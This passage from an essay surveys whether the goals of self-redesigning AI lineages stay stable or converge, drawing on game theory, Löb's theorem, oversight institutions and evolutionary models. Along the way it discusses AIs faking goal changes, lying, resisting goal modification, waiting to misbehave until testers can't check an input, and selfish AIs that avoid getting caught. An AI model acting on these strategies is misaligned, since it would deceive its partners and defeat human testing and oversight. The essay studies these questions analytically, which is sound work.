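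Only an extremely short-sighted agent would be indifferent in this last way. If a probe plans to mine iron today and bend it into paperclips tomorrow, dropping the goal overnight would already defeat its plan. An AI that launches a probe on a 500-year flight presumably cares what happens when it arrives, so the AIs that spread across a galaxy are unlikely to be this short-sighted, at least when they set out.

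The timing problem also concerns what rationality permits, not what AIs will do. An AI that always picks the action with the most expected future paperclips will refuse to change its goal, whether or not changing it would be irrational. The preservation argument therefore still holds for agents that care how the future turns out, judge it by their present goals and foresee the effects of changing them. Intelligence alone doesn't guarantee these traits. For example, a more intelligent hedonistic agent would find the bug in the chess program sooner than a less intelligent one.

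### Goals that recommend their own replacement

Even an agent of the right kind will change its goals if doing so serves its current goals. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing the left button makes it want only to push the right one, and pushing the right button makes it want only to push the left. If the AI pushes neither button, it keeps its goal but never achieves it. If it pushes the left button, it then alternates between the two, and half of its pushes are on the left. Its goals never stabilise, although it acts rationally at every step.

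Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes a utility function that counts how long the utility function stored in the agent has the value zero. The agent maximises it best by overwriting the stored function with one that is always zero. Bostrom gives a more natural example, an agent that wants to become the sort of agent that is motivated by compassion.

An agent can also have reason to change its goal to save the resources used to store it. Suppose one clause of a probe's goal covers a situation with a one in a billion chance of arising, and would be worth a million paperclips if it did. The clause is worth a thousandth of a paperclip on average, so if storing it takes a paperclip's worth of metal, the probe should delete it. Omohundro thinks this will rarely matter, and the deletion would hardly ever affect what the probe does.

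Some apparent changes of goal are only learning. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. When the AI finds a proof, its behaviour may change completely, but its goal already covered both cases.

### A game in which changing goals pays

Other agents provide a more important reason to change terminal goals. Suppose a lineage that makes paperclips wants to borrow mining machines from a lineage that calculates pi, and promises to build computers in return. The table gives the results in trillions.

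| Outcome | Paperclips | Digits of pi |
|---|---|---|
| The pi lineage refuses to lend | 10 | 10 |
| It lends, and the paperclip lineage repays | 20 | 20 |
| It lends, and the paperclip lineage keeps everything | 30 | 0 |

Once the paperclip lineage has the machines, it can make 30 trillion paperclips by keeping everything or 20 trillion by repaying, so it keeps everything. The pi lineage expects this and refuses to lend, and both end up with 10. Now suppose the paperclip lineage first rewrites its goal, where the pi lineage can see it, so that a broken promise counts as a loss of 15 trillion paperclips. Keeping everything would now score only 15 trillion, so it would repay. Any penalty above 10 trillion would have the same effect. The pi lineage therefore lends, and the paperclip lineage gets 20 trillion paperclips instead of 10 trillion. It does better by its original goal because it gave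 that goal up.

Miller and colleagues describe a game of this form and give three conditions that probably cover most such cases: the AI expects the change to serve its old utility function better, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. In the example, lending gets the pi lineage 20 if the change is real and nothing if it is fake, while refusing gets it 10, so it should lend only if it thinks the change is more than 50% likely to be real.

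The paperclip lineage would get the most, 30, by faking the change. Miller and colleagues therefore expect AIs to look for evidence that is hard to fake, and to worry about hidden code that could switch a partner back to its old goal. The changed AI would search for such code too, because it now wants to keep its new goal. Reputation could sometimes replace these checks, but it works less well among AIs that can rewrite themselves, since one that had broken its word could make itself trustworthy before the next deal.

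Deterrence can also give an AI reason to change its goals. An AI might rewrite itself to value revenge, even at great harm to itself, and show its enemies that it had done so. If they believed it and never attacked, it would never suffer that harm. Omohundro credits this exception to Carl Shulman. In another case from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maker that expects to meet enemies makes itself hate green paperclips. The enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which produces more paperclips, as its earlier self wanted.

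None of this contradicts the theorem about realistic agents, because the theorem assumes that the world doesn't respond to changes in an agent's code. In the lending game, the pi lineage inspects the paperclip lineage's code and responds to it. The paperclip lineage still judges everything by its present goal, so only the fourth premise of the preservation argument fails.

Changing goals isn't always necessary, either. If the paperclip lineage could leave a deposit worth 11 trillion paperclips, breaking its promise would get it only 19 trillion, so it would repay without changing its goal. Miller and colleagues also set aside which decision theory a rational AI would use. An AI that kept every promise it benefited from being able to make might never need to value promise-keeping for its own sake.

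### Where strategic changes lead

If strategic changes always pushed AIs towards the same goals, such as honesty, they might produce convergence. But Miller and colleagues describe a case where an AI does better if it can lie. The AI has a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the fields around one whose strength it can't determine. Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 0 and 8 to the AI. If the AI can't lie, it will announce that its castle is strong whenever that's true, so the attacker will infer from silence that the castle is weak, and the AI will average 5. If everyone knows that the AI can lie, nobody will believe what it says, and it will always get 8. But if a raid left it with only 4, it would do better if it couldn't lie.

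Bargaining can lead even identical AIs to adopt different goals. Suppose two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing, and one visibly changes its goals so that it would rather get nothing than accept less than $80. The other then does best by accepting $20. If it had adopted the same new goal, both would have got nothing. So two copies that began with the same goal could each gain from becoming different from the other.

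A series of goal changes can also leave an agent with a goal far from its original one. In a story from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance and agree to value the two products equally. They then meet a powerful AI whose goal favors thumbtacks and opposes paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt that goal. Suppose war would leave 10 units of each product, and surrender would produce 30 units of thumbtacks and no paperclips. With half weight on each product, the allies score war at 10 and surrender at 15, so they surrender. The former paperclip maker now aims to rid the universe of paperclips, although it chose correctly at each step by the goal it had at the time.

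The AI could have avoided this by adding a clause to its first change, forbidding any later change that would be worse by the standards of its original goal. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI might add such a clause every time it changes its goal, so that each new goal has to be an improvement by the standards of all the earlier ones. Changes would then probably become rarer, because each new goal would have to pass more tests.

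The case for convergence is strongest when AIs are fighting for survival. Miller and colleagues imagine AIs that meet in random pairs every day. An AI wins more resources if it devotes a larger share *p* of its utility function to influencing others. If AIs that fall slightly behind die, *p* should approach 1, and the survivors should end up with almost the same utility function. This assumes that they all have the same technology and can't agree to limit the competition. Even survivors with similar code might have different aims, because "my promises" and "my allies" refer to different things for each lineage. An AI with no serious rivals has no strategic reason to change its utility function.

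### Minds without a settled goal

The preservation argument assumes an agent with definite terminal goals, which some minds may not have. Bostrom observes that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are. For example, someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, even if they don't care much about children when they decide. Bostrom also imagines programs that swap memories and skills so freely that they work more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate agents.

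Omohundro expects AIs to clarify their goals, since an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources and gain nothing. Suppose a mind prefers making paperclips to calculating pi, calculating pi to creating happiness, and creating happiness to making paperclips. It would give up a few resources for each swap and end up with the goal it started with. But it may not fix this if it doesn't expect anyone to offer such swaps. Bostrom makes a similar point about inconsistent beliefs, which do little harm to an agent that doesn't expect to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them.

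If such a mind becomes consistent, what it ends up wanting depends on which preference it reverses. It ranks pi highest if it reverses the first, happiness if it reverses the second, and paperclips if it reverses the third. Three copies of one mind could therefore settle on three different goals, and each copy would have reason to protect its own.

### Differences that last

Where the preservation argument holds, it holds for every ordinary goal. A lineage that wants paperclips and one that wants happiness have equal reason to refuse to adopt each other's goals. If ten lineages with ten different goals each hold a tenth of the galaxy, two probes picked at random will share a goal 10% of the time. If no lineage gains territory or changes its goal, that figure will be the same a billion years later. Like accurate copying, goal preservation therefore supports stabilisation and counts against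 convergence, unless all the lineages started with the same goal.

Goal preservation might even stabilise lineages that begin with no interest in keeping their goals. Suppose their goals change at random, and each redesign has a 1% chance of producing an agent that protects whatever goal it has. Almost all the lineages would stop changing goals within 1,000 redesigns, as in the first Markov chain, but each would keep whatever goal it had when such an agent appeared.

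An AI may also fix its goals before it has finished learning them. Everitt and colleagues point out that if an AI learns its values through changes to its utility function, a realistic agent will want to rewrite itself so that it stops learning. Two AIs that would eventually have learned the same values could therefore stop at different points and keep different, half-learned versions.

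## Can an agent keep its goals while redesigning itself without end?

An agent that wants to keep its goals could still change them by mistake when it redesigns itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage that Tomasik quotes, argues that an AI which doesn't prove its changes correct is bound to go wrong at some point in a billion self-modifications, because each one carries a separate chance of failure. If that chance is one in a million, the probability that the goals survive all billion redesigns is 0.999999^1,000,000,000, or about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

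### How fast the risks must shrink

Goals can survive forever if redesigning becomes safer quickly enough. Let *p*ₖ be the chance that redesign number *k* corrupts the goal, and suppose the risks are independent and each is below 1. The chance that the goal survives every redesign is the product of all the terms (1 − *p*ₖ). This product is above zero exactly when the sum of the risks, *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + …, is finite.

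If a redesign has probability *p* of losing the goal, the goal survives it with probability 1 − *p*, which is at most e^(−*p*). The chance of surviving the first *n* redesigns is therefore at most e^(−*s*), where *s* is the sum of their risks. If this sum grows without limit, the chance falls to zero. If the sum stays finite, then after some point the remaining risks add up to less than 1/2. The chance that any later redesign loses the goal can't exceed that remaining sum, so a goal that reaches this point has a better than even chance of lasting forever. The goal also has some chance of getting that far, since only finitely many redesigns come before.

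Suppose the risk that redesign *k* changes the agent's goals is 1/*k*, counting from *k* = 2 so that the first risk isn't 100%. The chance that the goals survive every redesign up to *n* is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (*n* − 1)/*n*. Everything cancels except 1/*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows. If the risk is 1/*k*² instead, each term is (*k* − 1)(*k* + 1)/*k*². Most of these factors cancel, leaving (*n* + 1)/(2*n*), which falls towards 1/2 but never below it.

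| Risk of redesign *k* | Goal survives to *k* = 1,000 | Survives to *k* = 1 billion | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million every time | 99.9% | Practically 0 | 0 |
| 1/*k* | 0.1% | 1 in a billion | 0 |
| 1/*k*² | 50.05% | 50% | 50% |

A lineage with a risk of 1/*k*² has a 25% chance of losing its goal in its first redesign. But after about 700,000 redesigns, its goal is more likely to have survived than that of a lineage with a steady risk of one in a million per redesign.

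The risks from successive redesigns may also not be independent. Suppose an AI checks every redesign by the same method, which has a 90% chance of being sound and never fails if it is. The AI's goals then have at least a 90% chance of surviving, whether it redesigns itself ten times or a trillion times. Yudkowsky makes a similar case for having an AI prove its changes correct. He accepts that such an AI could still fail for other reasons, but thinks it at least has a chance of lasting.

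### Why a smarter successor is hard to check

An agent can't check a smarter successor by predicting what it will do. If it could, it would already be as smart as the successor, just as a chess player who could predict every move of a stronger player would already play as well. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle in a paper introduced by *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of AI safety. The agent therefore has to judge its successor by general properties, such as the successor's goals and how it reasons.

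*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose a probe acts only when it can prove, in some formal system *T*, that the action serves its goal, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't predict which missions the successor will choose, but it could approve the successor if it could prove that any mission provably good in *T* is in fact good. Such a proof seems easy, since the probe already relies on *T* for its own decisions.

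Löb's theorem (1955) shows that if a proof system *T* can do basic arithmetic and proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true", then *T* also proves *S*. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system therefore can't trust its own proofs of a statement unless it can already prove that statement.

The proof uses a sentence *X* that refers to itself: "If *T* proves *X*, then *S*."

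1. Suppose *T* proves *X*. *T* can verify its own proofs, so it also proves "*T* proves *X*". Together these give *S*, so *T* proves *S*.
2. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if *T* proves *X*, then *T* proves *S*".
3. By assumption, *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S*". Joining this to the sentence in step 2 gives "if *T* proves *X*, then *S*".
4. But that sentence is *X*. *T* has therefore proved *X*, and by step 1 it proves *S*.

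To approve the successor, the probe would have to trust *T* about every possible mission. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that every mission is good, including a mission to fly into a star.

The probe can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let *T*₁ be *T* plus the assumption that whatever *T* proves is true, let *T*₂ be *T*₁ plus the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₁₀₀ can trust one that uses *T*₉₉, which can trust one that uses *T*₉₈. After 100 redesigns, the lineage reaches *T* and can't approve another successor. A lineage could start much higher, but it would still run out of steps, and each successor would be able to prove less than its maker.

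### Partial ways round Löb's theorem

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests replacing proofs with estimates that later arguments can overturn. If a probe trusts its own methods, learning that a good argument exists for expecting a mission to succeed should make it more confident, even before it sees the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to forbid such self-trust, but the paper only calls it plausible and doesn't prove that it works.

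Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if agents can reason about themselves with sentences like *X*. It offers two replacements that avoid the problem. Any such logic must give up or limit something the four-step proof uses.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes letting the new agent think but not act. The original agent then only has to decide whether to trust particular conclusions, which is easier than approving everything the new agent might do. For an AI that rewrites itself, this could mean leaving some parts of its source code unchanged, so the method doesn't cover unlimited redesign.

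*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results for agents that reason with probabilities, to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply. These agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses one plan covering every situation. The paper shows that such an agent never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, because another plan has the same outward behaviour without the modification.

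Like the theorem about realistic agents, this result assumes that the world doesn't respond to the agent's code, so it doesn't cover cases like the lending game. It also avoids the problem that the Vingean principle raises, because an agent that plans everything in advance never has to trust a smarter successor.

Another version of the theory chooses each action separately, which is more realistic but can give an agent a worse result than planning its actions together. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which one it pressed, and chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is more than two thirds sure that it pressed red the first time, pressing red again has the higher expected payoff, even though pressing green both times pays more. Such an agent has reason to rewrite itself to use the version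 that plans all its actions at once. Demski and colleagues can rule this out only by assuming that the agent never faces such situations, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistics, because they depend on assumed probabilities about the environment and about the agent's own memory. This is true of any single proof, but if a billion proofs all depend on the same assumption about the environment, the agent and its successors take that risk only once. Each redesign brings a new risk of memory faults, although error correction can make them extremely rare. The greater difficulty is whether anyone can write down the goal precisely enough to prove anything about it.

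### When the goal's concepts stop fitting the world

An AI can also learn that its goal depends on a false picture of the world, which Peter de Blanc called an ontological crisis in 2011. Forethought considers this an especially difficult form of drift because an AI has to define most goals in terms of other concepts, which may change as it learns.

Suppose an AI believes in absolute time, as Newton did, and wants as many paperclips as possible to exist across the galaxy at the same moment. It then discovers relativity. Two probes moving apart at a thousandth of the speed of light can disagree by about 50 years over what is happening "now" at a star 50,000 light years away, so the goal no longer specifies a single number to maximise. The AI could define "the same moment" relative to its home star or to the average motion of the galaxy, or it could count all the paperclips that ever exist.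 These goals rank some futures differently, and the original goal doesn't determine which one to adopt.

If two branches of the lineage separately discovered that the concept of time in their goal needed replacing, they could choose different replacements. Their goals would then diverge, even though they started with the same code and no bit ever flipped. A proof that the successor would serve the goal wouldn't prevent this, because the proof would use the old concept of time.

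Discoveries can also reveal that two goals are the same. A lineage that wants water and one that wants H₂O would learn that they had always wanted the same thing. But we have no general reason to expect this of goals like paperclips and happiness.

### Revisions that approach a fixed point

If an AI can't avoid revising its goals, it might at least make the revisions smaller and smaller. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, proposes giving an AI a "metagoal" of this kind. Let *d* measure the distance between two goals. The metagoal is that each change should be smaller than the one before by at least some factor *c*, which is less than 1:

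*d*(*G*ₙ₊₁, *G*ₙ) < *c* · *d*(*G*ₙ, *G*ₙ₋₁)

If the first change has size 1 and *c* is 0.9, the changes add up to less than 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. The goal therefore approaches a limit within 10 of its starting point.

This condition doesn't make different lineages approach the same limit. Suppose each lineage's goal puts some percentage of its weight on happiness and the rest on paperclips. One lineage starts with 0% on happiness and moves up by 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, approaching 20%. Another starts at 100% and moves down by the same amounts, approaching 80%. Both satisfy the metagoal, but their limits are 60 points apart.

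For convergence, the rule for revising goals has to bring any two goals closer together. If *F* turns each goal into the next one, the condition is

*d*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) ≤ *c* · *d*(*x*, *y*)

for every pair of goals *x* and *y*. By the contraction mapping theorem, such a rule has exactly one fixed point, and repeated revision leads there from every starting point. Suppose the rule is to halve the weight on happiness and add 40. A lineage that starts at 0 goes to 40, 60, 70 and 75, while one that starts at 100 goes to 90, 85, 82.5 and 81.25. Both approach 80. Goertzel argues that the metagoal would make *F* a contraction on average, but the two lineages that stay 60 points apart show that shrinking changes alone aren't enough.

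Even then, lineages converge only if their rules have the same fixed point. If another lineage halves the weight and adds 10, it approaches 20 from any starting point. The theorem can explain why lineages that share a way of revising goals would come to agree, but not why they would share it.

Goertzel also uses Schauder's theorem, which requires only that the revision rule be continuous and that the set of possible goals be convex and compact (roughly, that it has no gaps and is bounded). The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be many, and a lineage may never reach any of them. For example, every goal is a fixed point if the rule is to keep the present goal. If the rule is to swap the two weights, the only fixed point is 50, but a lineage that starts at 20 alternates between 20 and 80 forever.

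Random disturbances would keep goals from settling completely. If each revision in the halving example also adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the weight keeps fluctuating around 80 with a standard deviation of about 1.15. The errors don't build up, because each revision halves what remains of earlier errors.

Goertzel lists several ways the method could fail, such as rare shocks, several stable states, or a metagoal that gradually loses its influence. The distance measure *d* could also miss important changes. If it counts changed bits, for example, flipping the sign of a goal is the smallest possible change. Goertzel still prefers metagoals to making part of an AI unchangeable, because the adaptable parts will often find ways around the fixed ones. If so, rules about which code an AI may rewrite could also fail.

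### Goals spread through a whole mind

These methods are easiest to apply when a goal is a separate piece of code. Tomasik thinks that advanced AI may instead consist of interacting parts, none of which contains the goal of the whole. Human brains work somewhat like this, with competing impulses that gain and lose strength. If a system's goals come from how its parts interact, replacing or retraining any part could change those goals.

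Tomasik also expects the goals of software to drift faster than human values have. Human values have stayed partly stable because brains are similar and evolve slowly, whereas an AI could change its whole architecture overnight. Proving that such changes are safe seems extremely difficult if the AI is a learned network that nobody can interpret. Tomasik suspects a trade-off between how much an AI can learn and how much anyone can prove about it. Competition might also push AIs to adopt improvements before checking them properly.

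Forethought accepts that learning might change an AI's values, and proposes keeping an institution made of such AIs stable mainly by resetting them. Whenever the institution faces an important or unfamiliar decision, a fresh copy of the mind that stores its original values judges the case. The copy learns only what it needs for that case, so changes don't accumulate from one case to the next. AIs doing routine work also go back to a tested state as often as possible.

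A judge may still drift from its original values while it learns about a case, so the institution uses several copies of the judge. Each copy hears the evidence and arguments in a different order, and the copies then compare their conclusions. If the order changes the verdict, something other than the original values is affecting it.

Suppose each judge has an independent 1% chance of drifting while reviewing a redesign. Even if all the judges who drift vote the same way, a majority of 11 judges goes wrong only about once in 2.3 billion redesigns. Over a billion redesigns, the chance of at least one wrong verdict is 36% with 11 judges and about 3 in 100 million with 21. Because the chance of a wrong verdict falls exponentially with the number of judges, a lineage can keep the risk of redesign *k* below 1/*k*² by increasing the number of judges in proportion to log *k*. The sum of the risks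 is then finite, so the goals could survive unlimited redesign.

Some jobs require long experience, and frequent resets would make AIs bad at them. Forethought suggests that less experienced copies could supervise the AIs that do these jobs. The supervisors might not know which action is best, but they could stop a disastrous one. They could also watch for changes in an AI's goals without reading the arguments that caused them, since those arguments might change the supervisors' goals too.

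Before using a new design, the institution would test it in simulated crises. If the new AI is only slightly more capable than its testers, several testers with extra computing power might be able to check it together. But an AI could wait to misbehave until it sees something the testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Forethought therefore proposes that the institution also inspect the AI's internal computations and supervise it whenever such an input appears. It concludes that an institution could, more likely than not, remove nearly all the internal drift it wanted to.

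### An argument that fools every judge

Majority voting doesn't help if every judge falls for the same argument. One reader of Forethought's essay gave the example of a civilisation that wants to create as much happiness as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument for a new way of arranging matter that would supposedly produce twice as much happiness. But the argument is convincing only because of a flaw in how all the civilisation's AIs reason, and the new arrangement produces something other than happiness. Resetting the judges wouldn't help either, because it would restore the flaw along with their original values.

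The civilisation could ban any reasoning that might change its values, like the institution mentioned earlier that stops all philosophical progress. But new technologies often raise philosophical questions, and whatever enforces the ban would have to recognise dangerous arguments without being fooled by them. Or the civilisation could commit permanently to one known way of producing happiness, but that method could be flawed or very wasteful.

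The civilisation could also use judges with very different designs, which are less likely to share a flaw. But minds that reason differently may also understand the goal differently. The civilisation would then have to decide whether a disagreement came from a reasoning error or from a slightly different goal.

### Would AIs refuse to improve themselves?

An AI that can't ensure its goals would survive a redesign might choose not to redesign itself. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs would have this reason not to improve themselves. People fear building smarter AIs because those AIs may not share their goals, and an AI deciding whether to build a smarter successor has the same problem.

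An AI can't ensure that its successor shares its goals just by copying its goal code. If the goal refers to "I", the successor would be a rival, because "I" would now refer to the successor. Even if the training code rewards both AIs for every paperclip in the universe, they may learn different goals from it. In Salib's example, an AI trained to make paperclips learns to value bending metal, while its improved successor learns to value casting it. The successor makes more paperclips but does less of the bending that the original AI values.

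Salib cites a real case of such mislearning. Researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in a virtual environment that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It had apparently learned to value collecting keys for its own sake.

Whether AIs would choose to improve themselves depends on the order in which they gain three abilities: improving themselves, understanding the danger of doing so, and giving a successor the goals they intend. Salib expects AIs to understand the danger first, since most people already understand it, and to solve the problem of passing on their goals last. If the AIs could decide, AI progress would then pause at roughly human level. If passing on goals turned out to be easy, AIs would improve themselves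 without pausing.

An AI might accept a redesign even if it risks losing its goal. Suppose a redesign would double an AI's output of paperclips, but has a 1% chance of creating a successor that makes none. The expected output rises by 98%, so an AI that maximises expected paperclips should accept. If it accepted 1,000 such redesigns, it would almost certainly lose its goal.

Output can't keep doubling forever, though. If a redesign multiplies output by *g* and has a risk *p* of reducing it to zero, the AI should accept only if (1 − *p*)*g* is at least 1. The goal's chance of surviving that redesign is then at least 1/*g*. If physics limits the total improvement to a factor of *M*, the chance of surviving every redesign the AI accepts is at least 1/*M*. This meets the condition for lasting forever, but if *M* is a trillion, the chance could be as low as one in a trillion. The AI would be more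 cautious if a failed successor might destroy paperclips as well as stop making them.

Refusing to redesign itself also doesn't stop an AI from learning. An AI that never changed its code could still discover relativity and have to decide what "at the same moment" means. Salib's pause is also temporary, since AIs would resume improving themselves once they could reliably pass on their goals. Goals would then last only if the remaining risks added up to a finite total, or if the AIs eventually ran out of improvements worth making.

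A pause also has to include every AI that could otherwise get ahead. Salib thinks AIs may find this easier to arrange than people do, because there might be few of them at first and they could show one another their code. But people might keep building more capable systems, and a single lineage that broke the pause could outgrow all the others.

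## Would competition between lineages select a single goal?

The AIs in a galaxy could end up sharing one goal even if none of them ever changed its own, because lineages with that goal might outgrow all the others. Suppose one lineage wants only to multiply, while another wants to create happiness and spends a tenth of its resources on this at every star before it launches new probes. The second lineage then launches nine probes from each star for every ten the first launches. If they start with equal numbers, after 100 generations the happiness lineage will have about one probe for every 38,000 of its rival's (0.9¹⁰⁰).

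### Why selection might leave only replicators

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson applies this reasoning to the front of a wave of interstellar colonists. In his model, probes land at stars, build up resources there and launch more probes towards unoccupied stars, which belong to whoever arrives first. If colonists could keep pace with the front and still grow in number, some could give up the extra growth to launch sooner or fly further, and they would become the new front. This continues until nobody has any growth left to trade for speed. A stable front therefore moves as fast as colonists can sustain, and on average only one probe from each star settles another, even if the star launches a million. A colony at the front that kept back resources for anything other than expansion would fall behind.

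Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or mutate, that colonies are free to act on them, and that colonization has gone on long enough for selection to shape the colonists at its frontier. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that selection has many generations to act on if colonists make short hops between stars, but only a few if they settle over long distances. The race for empty stars also ends once every star has an owner, and a lineage can then grow only by taking stars from others.

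Bostrom argued in 2004 that competition could also change what minds are like inside, since minds that gave up leisure and pleasure might outcompete those that kept them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues more generally that AIs will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AIs could meet these conditions even without reproducing, since an AI that imitates an earlier one also resembles it. They could also pass through millions of generations in a human lifetime.

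Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. For example, an AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", so it will usually do better. But Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour, and compares such AIs to lions, which kill the cubs of rival males without intending to spread their genes.

For terminal goals to converge, AIs would also have to start wanting survival, resources or copies for their own sake. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls this kind of change, in which an instrumental goal becomes terminal, "intrinsification". Something similar seems to have happened to humans, who enjoy food for its own sake although natural selection favored eating only because it helped them have descendants. But our distant ancestors couldn't have worked out that eating would have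 this effect, whereas an AI that wants paperclips and can plan will mine iron without valuing mining for its own sake. If it protects its goals, it will also resist coming to value mining that way. So if lineages can preserve their goals, selection has to work mainly by replacing some lineages with others.

### Breeding, going feral and planning ahead

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AIs may meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that these are too weak to predict selfishness. Dogs meet them too, but many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. Competition between companies needn't favour dangerous products either. Airlines compete hard, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety.

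In the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, offspring inherit their traits from a few parents, changes are small, and no intelligent agent chooses who reproduces. AI development is less Darwinian by this standard, because developers borrow ideas from their rivals, replace whole designs at once and choose which systems to release.

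Boudry and Friederich say that an AI "goes feral" when it gains control of its own reproduction, as a probe light years from any human would. They agree that if feral AIs competed blindly for many generations, the survivors would probably strive for dominance and survival. But they doubt the competition would be blind, because superintelligent AIs could plan their own evolution and would have no reason to leave it to chance.

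This objection works better within a lineage than between lineages. The happiness lineage could plan every redesign perfectly and still end up outnumbered 38,000 to one, because it doesn't control how many probes its rival launches. To avoid this, it would have to devote fewer resources to happiness or agree with its rival to limit the race. Hanson (2008) similarly argues that our descendants' "personalities" will depend on how strongly they coordinate.

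Selection for goals is also weaker when lineages copy each other's inventions. Suppose the paperclip lineage invents a better engine. If its rivals can't copy the engine, the goal of making paperclips spreads along with it, but if the pi lineage copies the design, the engine spreads without the goal.

### What the Price equation says

The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, separates selection from changes in inheritance. Let *z* be the value of any trait in an individual, *f* its fitness and *z′* the average value of the trait in its offspring. A bar marks an average over the population. From one generation to the next, the average trait changes by

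Δ*z̄* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + E*ₛ*[*z′* − *z*]

The covariance in the first term is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

Suppose half the AIs want to multiply (*z* = 1) and half want happiness (*z* = 0). Multipliers leave 1.2 descendants on average and happiness seekers leave 1, so the overall mean is 1.1. After one generation, the multipliers' share is 0.6/1.1, or 54.5%, so the first term is 4.5 percentage points. If AIs copy their goals exactly, the second term is zero, and the share keeps rising towards 100%.

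Now suppose one in ten of the multipliers' offspring wants happiness instead, perhaps because a redesign went wrong. The second term is then −5.5 points, and the multipliers' share falls to 49.1%. It keeps falling toward 40%, where the two terms cancel. Selection for a goal therefore needs reliable inheritance. Error correction and goal preservation keep each lineage's goal fixed, but they also make it easier for the fittest lineage's goal to displace the rest.

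If the trait is fitness and offspring are exactly as fit as their parents, the equation becomes Δ*f̄* = Var(*f*)/*f̄*, a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Variance can't be negative, so mean fitness rises as long as some AIs are fitter than others. It stops rising when all are equally fit, even though they could still have many different goals.

### A model of AIs that design their successors

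*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) adapts this mathematics to AIs that deliberately redesign themselves. Biological models often treat evolution as a random walk among a fixed set of genotypes, where mutations can be undone. Harris instead uses an infinite tree of programs, in which each program designs possible successors and no branch leads back to an earlier program.

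Let *Qₘₙ* be the probability that program *n* proposes program *m* as its successor. The fitness *fₙ* is the amount of computing resources that humans give to *n*'s descendants. If *yₙ*(*t*) is the amount of program *n* in generation *t*, then

*yₘ*(*t* + 1) = Σₙ *Qₘₙ* *fₙ* *yₙ*(*t*)

A program's own fitness doesn't determine how well its descendants do in the long run. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 but all its descendants have fitness 2. After ten generations, one unit of A has become 3 units and one unit of B has become 2⁹, or 512.

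Harris measures this long-run success by the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply in each generation. If *Zₙ*(*s*) is the amount of *n*'s descendants after *s* generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is

*gₙ* = lim *Zₙ*(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* → ∞

The exponent is 1 for A and 2 for B. A lineage with a lower exponent than the population's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, however well it does at first. No descendant can have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's.

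Fitness needn't rise in this model. The tree might be a single chain in which every program designs a slightly worse one. Harris shows that fitness approaches its maximum under two conditions. First, the fitness of reachable programs has an upper limit, *f*\*. Second, every program has a probability of at least η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only produces copies of itself. This second condition is called η-locking.

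The proof is easiest to follow with numbers. Let *f*\* be 2 and η be 10%, and consider the locked programs with fitness above 1.9. They multiply by more than 1.9 in each generation. The rest of the population can't grow that fast:

- Programs with fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9.
- Unlocked programs with higher fitness multiply by at most 2, but at least a tenth of their offspring are locked copies that join the fast group. This leaves a factor of at most 1.8.

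The fast group's share therefore approaches 100%. The same argument works with 1.99 or 1.999 in place of 1.9, so mean fitness approaches 2.

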